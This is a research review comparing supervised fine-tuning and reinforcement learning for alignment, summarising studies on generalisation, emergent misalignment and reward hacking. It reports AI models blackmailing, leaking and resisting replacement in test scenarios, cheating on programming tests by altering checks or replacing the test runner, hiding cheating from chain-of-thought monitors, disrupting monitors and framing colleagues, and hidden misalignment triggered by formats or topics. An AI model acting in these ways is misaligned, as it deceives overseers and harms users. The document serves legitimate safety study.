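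Two rewards then grade an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The rubric reward is the share of the $M$ rubric items that the answer meets, and the spec reward is the share of the $K$ sections of the spec that it respects. RL uses their product:

$$R(x,y) = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{rubric}_j(x,y)\right) \times \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{spec}_k(x,y)\right)$$

Qwen scores each term in the sums as 0 or 1. An answer that meets four of five rubric items and follows six of eight sections of the spec gets $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. Because the two rewards are multiplied, a perfect rubric score cannot make up for ignoring the spec.

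For SFT, Qwen wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the spec included in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues kept the answer with the best rubric score among those that satisfied the whole spec. They then removed the spec from the prompt and trained Qwen to reproduce that answer and its chain of thought. For RL, they ran GRPO with eight answers per prompt and used the spec only for grading. The graders saw the final answers but not the chains of thought.

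This is an unusually favorable form of SFT. The examples come from the model itself, they reflect the same two rewards as RL, and the model wrote them with help it will not have later. SFT also drew on about 228,000 sampled answers, twice as many as RL.

### Four tests and three rival methods

The training data contained only single messages and replies. Zhang and colleagues then used four tests of conduct:

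- Agentic Misalignment puts the model in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learns that it is about to be replaced. The score is the percentage of runs in which it resorts to blackmail, leaks information or takes an action that amounts to murder, averaged over three scenarios.
- InstrumentalEval has 76 prompts that tempt the model to evade shutdown, hide its behavior or seek power in other ways. The score is the percentage in which it does.
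- AgentHarm measures how far the model carries out harmful requests with tools, and how well it completes harmless tasks that need the same tools.
- SycophancyEval measures how often the model ends with the right answer after a user questions its first one.

They also built simpler versions of two existing methods, using the same spec but plainer prompts without rubrics. Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about a written safety specification before it answers. The original method combines SFT and RL, so its results can't show what each contributes, but Zhang and colleagues ran them separately. In their version of Constitutional AI, the model criticizes its own answers against the spec, rewrites them and trains on the revisions with SFT. A third baseline used SFT on STAR-1, a small public dataset of safety examples with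 reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Lower scores are better in the first three columns:

| Training | Agentic Misalignment | InstrumentalEval | AgentHarm, harmful | AgentHarm, harmless | SycophancyEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 56.6 | 22.6 | 76.6 | 84.2 |
| SIGMA, SFT | 3.8 | 19.7 | 14.8 | 76.7 | 86.3 |
| SIGMA, RL | 9.0 | 28.9 | 14.9 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| Deliberative alignment, SFT | 11.6 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 71.8 | 86.7 |
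| Deliberative alignment, RL | 25.1 | 36.8 | 16.4 | 74.8 | 83.2 |
| Constitutional AI | 35.3 | 50.0 | 26.0 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| STAR-1 | 27.2 | 52.6 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

With both SFT and RL, good conduct learned from written dilemmas carried over to an agent that sends email, and results improved on all four tests. SFT was clearly ahead only on Agentic Misalignment. It led by 7 of 76 prompts on InstrumentalEval, but the margins of error overlap. The two methods were nearly tied on AgentHarm and SycophancyEval.

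Each reward alone improved only one of the two benchmarks. RL with the spec reward lowered the Agentic Misalignment score to 16.0 but slightly raised the score on AgentHarm, which measures compliance with harmful tasks, to 26.7. RL with the rubric reward lowered the AgentHarm score to 16.1, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as ineffective on Agentic Misalignment.

### How much the lead of SFT means

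Splitting Agentic Misalignment into its three scenarios shows where the difference between SFT and RL comes from. The last three rows show results from the same test with the model's reasoning switched off.

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking | Murder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.3 | 73.3 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| SFT | 9.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| RL | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Before training, no reasoning | 84.0 | 89.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 |
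| SFT, no reasoning | 47.0 | 24.3 | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| RL, no reasoning | 47.3 | 19.3 | 31.0 | 32.5 |

SFT's whole advantage comes from the blackmail scenario. Zhang and colleagues ran each scenario 300 times, so sampling noise can't explain a difference this large. But results from one scenario can't show which method would do better across many kinds of temptation.

Small changes to the data also changed the score as much as the choice of method did. When Zhang and colleagues ran SFT with only one attempt at writing a pair from each starting scenario, the average was 9.8, slightly worse than RL's 9.0 on the full dataset. With two attempts it was 1.1, and with eight it was 3.8. Without the step in which Qwen checks and revises its training problems, the RL model's average rose to 20.3 and its blackmail rate to 61 percent.

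The deliberative alignment baselines show the same order, with SFT 13.5 points ahead of RL. This makes it less likely that SIGMA's result is a fluke, but the RL baseline was trained only on the spec reward, which was weak. In a pilot, every answer Qwen wrote with the spec in its prompt already satisfied the judge. If most answers written without the spec did too, GRPO would have had little to learn from.

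Without reasoning, RL does better than SFT on Agentic Misalignment. More of SFT's improvement seems to depend on the chain of thought. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the SFT model recites clauses of the spec from memory, with their reference codes, while the RL model raises the same ethical concerns in its own words. Reciting the rules evidently helps, but it helps less when a developer turns off reasoning to save time or money.

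SFT and RL also affected the model's other abilities differently. SFT lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 85.2 to 82.0 and on MMLU-Pro from 86.8 to 84.7, while RL left both nearly unchanged. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, RL lowered the score from 91.5 to 88.4 and SFT raised it slightly. Neither method made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

The tests were also partly familiar from training, despite the change from chat to email. A third of the categories used to write training problems concerned a model tempted to serve itself, avoid oversight or protect its goals, as in Agentic Misalignment. The spec also forbids undermining human oversight. So the training covered the principle and the type of conflict, though not the actions or the setting.

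### RL ahead on harmful requests

Jia and colleagues compared SFT and RL in a more conventional way, using smaller reasoning models. For SFT, they used three public datasets of safety examples with long chains of thought, including STAR-1. For RL, they used only the prompts from STAR-1, let the model write its own answers and scored them with a separate reward model. The AttaQ score measures the safety of answers to adversarial questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The AIR-Bench score is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

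| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 39.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
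| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 60.1 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

RL had the highest safety scores for both models. Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT gives unstable safety gains and damages reasoning, while RL improves safety consistently. The table supports the claim that SFT's safety gains are unstable across datasets, since SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe than it was before training. But they never ran RL on the SafeChain or R2D-R1 prompts, so RL's results might have varied with the data too. When both methods used STAR-1, the difference between them was much smaller, at two or three hundredths on AttaQ and seven percentage points on AIR-Bench. SFT on STAR-1 also did little harm to reasoning.

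STAR-1 worked poorly on a third model, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which differs from the others in design and training data. SFT raised Granite's AttaQ score by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model, which started with a lower score but ended with a higher one. Jia and colleagues suspect this is because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, and the DeepSeek model had already learned from R1's answers. In support, they show that the STAR-1 text is less probable under Granite. RL, which used Granite's own answers, made the model safer than SFT did in most categories of harm.

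They also tested how narrowing relates to safety by measuring the DeepSeek model's uncertainty about the next token after words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought may change course. On harmful questions, this uncertainty fell from 0.24 bits to 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On competition mathematics, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after RL. At these points, RL narrowed the model's options more than SFT did on harmful questions, where a firm refusal was appropriate, and less on mathematics, where the model needed to explore. However, all three models were given text that the original model had written, so the figures don't show how varied their own reasoning would be.

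Both safety measures may favor RL. A model could get a perfect AIR-Bench score by refusing everything. AttaQ scores come from a reward model. It isn't the one used in training, but an RL model that learned to get high scores from one reward model may also get them from another.

### Why the rankings differ

STAR-1, a set of SFT data, appears in both studies and explains a good part of the disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model trained with SFT on STAR-1 misbehaved in 27.2 percent of Agentic Misalignment runs, three times as often as SIGMA's RL model. Replacing STAR-1 with SIGMA's own SFT data lowered the rate to 3.8 percent, 5.2 points below the RL model. The choice of SFT data therefore changed the rate more than the choice between SFT and RL did, and comparing the RL model only with the STAR-1 model would make RL appear to generalize better.

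SIGMA's SFT examples came from the model being trained, while STAR-1's came from DeepSeek-R1. This fits the earlier finding that a model learns better, and forgets less, from answers close to its own. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Constitutional AI baseline also used the model's own answers and did worse than STAR-1 on Agentic Misalignment. SIGMA's examples were also based on harder problems, and the best of 16 answers was selected using a rubric.

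The two studies also differed in their rewards. Jia and colleagues' RL learned from a separate reward model, which gave it outside information about good answers that their SFT lacked. In SIGMA, SFT and RL both depended on Qwen's own judgments, but SFT had the advantage of seeing the spec.

Model size and the type of test may matter too. A 27-billion-parameter model can probably write and grade dilemmas that a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model could not. Jia and colleagues tested whether models refuse bad requests, while Agentic Misalignment tests whether a model does harm without being asked. Zhang and colleagues found no difference between SFT and RL on AgentHarm, where the request itself is harmful.

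Neither study used SFT to train Jia and colleagues' models on the models' own best answers, as chosen by the same reward model used for RL. Without that comparison, the two studies together provide more evidence about the value of good safety data than about the training method.

### Explanations and demonstrations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked more closely at what makes such data good. They work at Anthropic, whose earlier Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in the Agentic Misalignment scenarios. Most of their experiments fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 with SFT and measured how often it misbehaved in three "honeypots", tests that offer a tempting way to do wrong:

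| SFT examples | Amount of data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with the assistant behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant also discussing its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand demonstrations of resisting nearly the same temptation had surprisingly little effect. Demonstrations that also explained the choice worked far better. The explanations appeared in the visible answer because the models had no separate chain of thought in these experiments.

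In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The examples involve no tools and no temptation for the assistant, yet training on them worked as well as training on a set of honeypots 28 times the size. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of its constitution as closely as possible, and without this step the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no training.

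The model trained on advice also did better outside the honeypots, with the best overall score on a broad automated audit of Claude's conduct. Training on honeypots had not reduced misbehavior on that audit. Two models can have the same low rate on one test and still generalize very differently. Kutasov and colleagues report the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the gap between 3.8 and 9.0 percent in SIGMA.

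They report "similar effects" from using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards, but give no figures. If the effects are similar, the content of the dilemmas matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

Their account of Claude 4 does show RL clearly failing to generalize. According to *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's shorter version of the report, most of Claude 4's alignment training was RLHF on ordinary chats without tools. This training worked in chats but did not stop the model from blackmailing people when it acted as an agent. A scaled-down version of the training, run on a smaller model, reduced agentic misbehavior only slightly before progress stopped.

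One remedy was to add descriptions of tools to the chat prompts used in RL and to vary the instructions that came with them. The tools had no use in those conversations, but models misbehaved substantially less as agents. Lin and colleagues fixed a similar problem with SFT in Sokoban by varying instructions that had always been the same. Training on data without tools can also carry over to agents, as SIGMA and the advice dataset show, so adding tools is one way to broaden the data but isn't required.

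Kutasov and colleagues believe that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that turn on people. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after first training each one on documents about a different spec. The two models generalized to different values. What a model learns from SFT or RL on conduct thus depends partly on what it has already learned about the kind of assistant it is.

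### Good conduct learned in one subject

The strongest evidence that RL itself can make good conduct generalize broadly comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote conversations in 12 subject areas to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). In a health conversation, for example, truthfulness might require correcting an unsupported medical claim. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

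They replaced 5 percent of an ordinary RL data mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of RL on the ordinary mix alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the average trait score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

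In a harder version of the experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations as the added data. The model still beat the ordinary one on 17 of 19 tests. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although the added data included no programming. In the reverse experiment, they left out all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on tests of health advice.

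The trait reward improved the model on seven of ten representative tests. With the same 5 percent of data but a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of them. This shows that the conversations alone did not cause the change and that the reward did. Few studies of alignment training establish this so clearly. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues did not run SFT on good answers to the same conversations, so the result doesn't show that RL was necessary.

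Some of the improvement came from greater caution. The share of refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only answers in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model was still ahead on 19 of 20 tests. But the scores were almost the same (0.551 against 0.549) on a test of scheming, meaning that a model secretly works against the people it serves, so the improvement on that test may have come mostly from refusing more often.

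### Attempts to undo the training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the new behavior persisted when they pushed the models to abandon it. They first told the models to act as careless medical advisers. The ordinary model's average score on health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to act as a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model was still responding to instructions.

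They then trained models to give bad medical advice, which can cause wider misconduct. The table shows how far the scores fell:

| Test | Model before RL | Model after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model trained with RL. The other model had no RL at all, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, a long run of ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

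They suggest that a little SFT may bring out a good character only shallowly, while RL entrenches it. Their experiments can't test this because they include no SFT model, and Kutasov and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues made with documents and better alignment examples did not fade during later RL, and conduct continued to improve. But Anthropic's RL includes safety training, so this is a mild test of persistence. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports another set of improvements and says that the company did not check whether they survive extensive RL on other tasks. A fair comparison would need to train one model with SFT and another with RL to the same level of good conduct and then try to undo both, and no study here does that.

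### Models that recognize a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only in tests, and better alignment training could even make this more likely if the model learns from it what testers look for. Tests for scheming are especially vulnerable to this problem. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI applied deliberative alignment to scheming. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a model may deliberately underperform or pursue unwanted goals while appearing aligned.

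One concern about SIGMA is that Qwen3.6-27B may have seen descriptions of the Agentic Misalignment scenarios in pretraining, since the scenarios were published in 2025 and the model came out in April 2026. The model misbehaved 79.1 percent of the time before it was trained on dilemmas, so any such knowledge did not make it behave well by default. But the training could have taught it to connect a familiar scenario with the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues mention test recognition as a limitation and leave it to future work. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this exposure by using models whose pretraining ended before the scenarios became public.

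Sixteen of Jagadeesh and colleagues' 53 tests draw on real conversations with OpenAI's products, with privacy protections. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, so the improvement is not limited to artificial tests. But the average gain on these 16 tests was only 3.6 points, while the overall average of 9.1 implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The artificial tests may have exaggerated the benefit, or real conversations may have left less room for improvement.

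They also checked whether the model had learned to hide misconduct. The share of misaligned behavior fell from 68.0 to 39.4 percent on the scheming test, and from 91.3 to 67.8 percent on a test of deceptive tool use. A second model that read the full record, including the chain of thought, became better at telling good behavior from bad on both tests. This is evidence against the model getting better at concealment, but the model might still have behaved well only because it recognized a test, which would leave no misconduct in the record to find.

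Despite these advances, a model trained on principles may not follow them as an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes four cases in which leading models from several developers misbehaved by sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels used to monitor AI systems and coaching whistleblowers.

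## Unwanted behavior that carries into new settings

In mathematics, navigation and other tasks, skills that a model learns through RL often hold up on unfamiliar inputs. Developers also use RL to teach models to be honest, refuse harmful requests and accept human oversight, so an optimist could argue that this good conduct should hold up on unfamiliar inputs too. Developers already depend on something like this. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train models on a selected set of tasks and expect the improvements to carry over to a much wider range of uses.

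The argument depends on having a reason to expect that RL teaches conduct that carries over to new settings, not on RL beating SFT on every test. There are at least two such reasons. RL rewards a result instead of a particular wording, so copying the surface of its examples helps a model less. RL also tends to keep a model close to its starting point, which should protect any good conduct it already has. This kind of carryover also occurred in OpenAI's training in beneficial traits, where conduct learned in health conversations improved behavior in programming.

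A model can keep a skill in a new setting and still use it wrongly. Keeping the skill only means that the model can still do the task. For its good conduct to carry over as well, the model must still choose the right action when it could take others.

### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and pits to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During RL training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

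Getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward in training, so RL could not favor one over the other. More practice on the same levels would have made the agent better at both. Imitation would not have distinguished the two goals either, because an expert who wanted the coin would also have run to the right in every example. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

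Training a model to behave well can leave the same ambiguity. If a model is rewarded for refusing harmful requests in a chat, it may learn to avoid causing harm, or only to write a refusal when a message resembles the ones in training. Both behaviors earn full reward until the model gets a task in which it can cause harm without writing anything objectionable.

### Policies that depend on a label

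Barzdukas and colleagues give a simple mathematical account of how such a failure can arise. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of $N$ fixed policies, and training changes only how often the model uses each one:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Let $r_i$ be the average reward of policy $i$ on the training prompts. Following the gradient of the total average reward changes each score $\eta_i$ at the rate

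$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\Big).$$

A policy gains weight when its average reward is higher than the mixture's. If one policy has an average reward of 0.6, another has 0, and each starts with half the weight, the mixture's average reward is 0.3. The first policy's score then rises at a rate of 0.15, and the second's falls at the same rate. These rates don't depend on what either policy does on prompts outside training.

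One paper proves that the weight of every policy with less than the highest training reward eventually shrinks to zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that started with more weight increase their lead over the other tied policies. So if a well-behaved policy and a badly behaved one earn the same reward in training, RL can strengthen whichever had more weight at the start.

To test the idea, Barzdukas and colleagues used SFT to train Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to answer as one of two characters. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question labeled A or B. "Alice" answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After SFT, the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then ran RL only on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers.

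After RL on questions labeled A, accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero. The original model had answered about 65 percent correctly, so the questions weren't too hard. The model now almost always answered as Alice, who refuses anything labeled B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The researchers found the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

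A larger version used six labels and 20 policies, and each policy answered only questions with three of the labels. RL on labels A, D and F raised accuracy on them to about 60 percent and lowered it to zero on B, C and E. Another version labeled the questions with years. RL on questions labeled 2025, and then on questions labeled 2026, improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. Developers who plan to keep a model reliable by retraining it on recent tasks might see a similar failure, although it was certain here because none of the policies answered questions labeled 2027.

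These experiments show that RL can greatly improve a model's performance on one set of tasks while the model fails completely on tasks that need exactly the same ability. But they prove only that such failures are possible. SFT had taught the model to depend on labels before RL began, and Barzdukas and colleagues call their set-up deliberately simple and artificial. The results also don't show that RL is worse than SFT, since more SFT on Alice's answers might well have had the same effect.

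### Bad advice in one subject, misconduct in others

In CoinRun, the intended goal failed to carry over, but unwanted behavior can also spread unexpectedly far beyond the training setting. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They used SFT to train GPT-4o and other models to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

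The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT only memorizes. A model that had only memorized its examples would write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. These models seem to have generalized in an unwanted way, learning something closer to a general disposition.

RL can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared RL with SFT. For SFT, they wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. Training on incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, but training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

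Wang and colleagues also used RL to train the reasoning model o3-mini in four subjects, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became more broadly misaligned as training went on, although it was never given bad answers to copy. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they suspect that training drew on something already present in the model.

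Researchers examined misaligned GPT-4o models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. In pretraining text, it was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other traits.

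Wang and colleagues repeated both experiments with versions of the models that had received no safety training. With RL, these versions became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones, but with SFT, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers. If so, good initial behavior offers some protection against a bad reward, which partly supports the optimistic argument. But they used GPT-4o for SFT and o3-mini for RL, so the difference could also come from the models.

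The length of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested many checkpoints during SFT and found that models usually learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. In one example, a model trained on insecure code had learned the task after eight steps and still behaved well, but after 40 steps it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Stopping early avoided emergent misalignment entirely in 71 percent of cases and kept 93 percent of the task performance on average. This resembles the early peak in SFT on the card game.

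The reward models used in RLHF can go wrong in the same way. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful one counted as better. In seven subjects left out of this training, one of the reward models went from never preferring the harmful answer to preferring it in 86 to 97 percent of pairs. Its overall score on a general evaluation fell by less than 5.5 points, so a developer who checked only that score could easily miss the change. RL against such a reward model would encourage harmful answers even in subjects that were absent from its fine-tuning data.

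### Models that learn to cheat

Reward hacking is a more realistic way for RL to teach misconduct than rewarding bad advice, which no developer sets out to do. Wang and colleagues studied an o3-mini model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL because its grader didn't detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80 percent of the time. A second copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

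The cheating model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, so it had not become generally malicious. But it was more likely than the honest copy to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks that interfered with its task. GPT-4o showed the same two changes after SFT on 6,000 examples of cheating, and it also invented more facts about events after its training data ended. This is one of the closest comparisons available, because RL and SFT taught much the same misconduct. With both methods, dishonesty spread beyond programming tests without the open malice that follows training on insecure code.

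Anthropic reported a stronger effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned to cheat in the company's own programming environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because the environments and models are private, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

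The researchers gave two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS competition programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In others, the prompt left them out, but the researchers had first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described them. In both cases, RL then rewarded any answer that passed the tests.

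All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, despite the request not to. With the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often six of the cheating models misbehaved, as percentages:

| Model after RL | Average of six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0 | 1 | 18 |
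| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4 | 7 | 27 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

(The prompt runs in the table had no KL penalty, and neither did the document runs.)

Most of the misconduct came from the last two tests, especially the one in which a model could frame a colleague. In the run with the highest average, the other five tests averaged only 2.4 percent. Cheating on code carried over to an unrelated kind of wrongdoing, but calling these models broadly misaligned would be an exaggeration.

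Learning to cheat explained only some of the misconduct. When Golechha and colleagues ran the same RL with the loopholes closed, Olmo 7B still became slightly more misaligned. With the loopholes open, the increase over this baseline was clearer for Olmo 32B. The documents alone had raised average misalignment for Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model before RL began. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned after RL, even though it had learned to cheat.

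For comparison, they also trained Olmo 32B with SFT on insecure code. Its average rose by about four points, roughly as much as it did after RL with a flawed reward.

Golechha and colleagues also found evidence that staying close to the original model may not always be safer. With a larger KL penalty, Olmo models more often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. The reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, but the answer used a loophole, so a developer who read the reasoning would be less likely to notice the cheating. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written while the reward still changed the answer. The researchers tested this in only a few runs and present it as a hypothesis.

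### Reinforcement learning without broad misalignment

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov removed the prompt and the documents. They let Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model discover the loopholes in programming environments, where exploiting them required many different kinds of cheating. Both models learned to cheat reliably. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating, and it found a way to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

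The cheating carried over only partly to new settings. The trained models cheated more often on several new tasks, including a chess game against a strong engine. In other environments, they missed loopholes that seemed obvious to the researchers, often because they gave up after trying one idea. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, not a general drive to obtain reward by any means.

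Broader misconduct stayed close to zero, both on Betley and colleagues' questions and on the six tests from Anthropic's study. The exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted a monitor but had also done so before RL. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to cause broader misconduct by telling the models during training that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. They reasoned that a model that broke such a rule might come to see itself as bad. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but no wider misalignment appeared.

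Both models did become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code. In these models, SFT spread bad behavior further than RL did, the opposite of what one would expect from "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes." A plausible reason is that RL reinforces what a model already does, whereas SFT can train it on text it would be unlikely to write. But the behaviors taught also differed, since SFT taught the models to write insecure code, which harms a user who trusted them, while RL taught them to cheat on tests, which mainly deceives the grader.

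Yudelson and Ivanov consider several other explanations. Earlier studies used a few loopholes that a model could memorize. This may encourage a model to form a single identity as a cheater, whereas a variety of loopholes may teach it separate tricks. The documents and prompts in other studies may also have led models to associate cheating with malice. Finally, Yudelson and Ivanov's own RL may have been too short or poorly tuned. They can't tell which of these explanations is right, so their result doesn't show that RL is safe when the reward has flaws.

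### Remedies that leave a trigger

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. After SFT on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 35 steps of training on secure code removed almost all of the misalignment. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Whether this is reassuring depends on what the tests can detect.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that similar repairs can leave bad behavior in place in situations that resemble the harmful training data. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and below 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python text.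 With only 20 percent insecure code in training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 percent of the time.

The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, the models learned from recipes in which every fish dish was poisonous and all the other dishes were safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned, even though the question wasn't about recipes.

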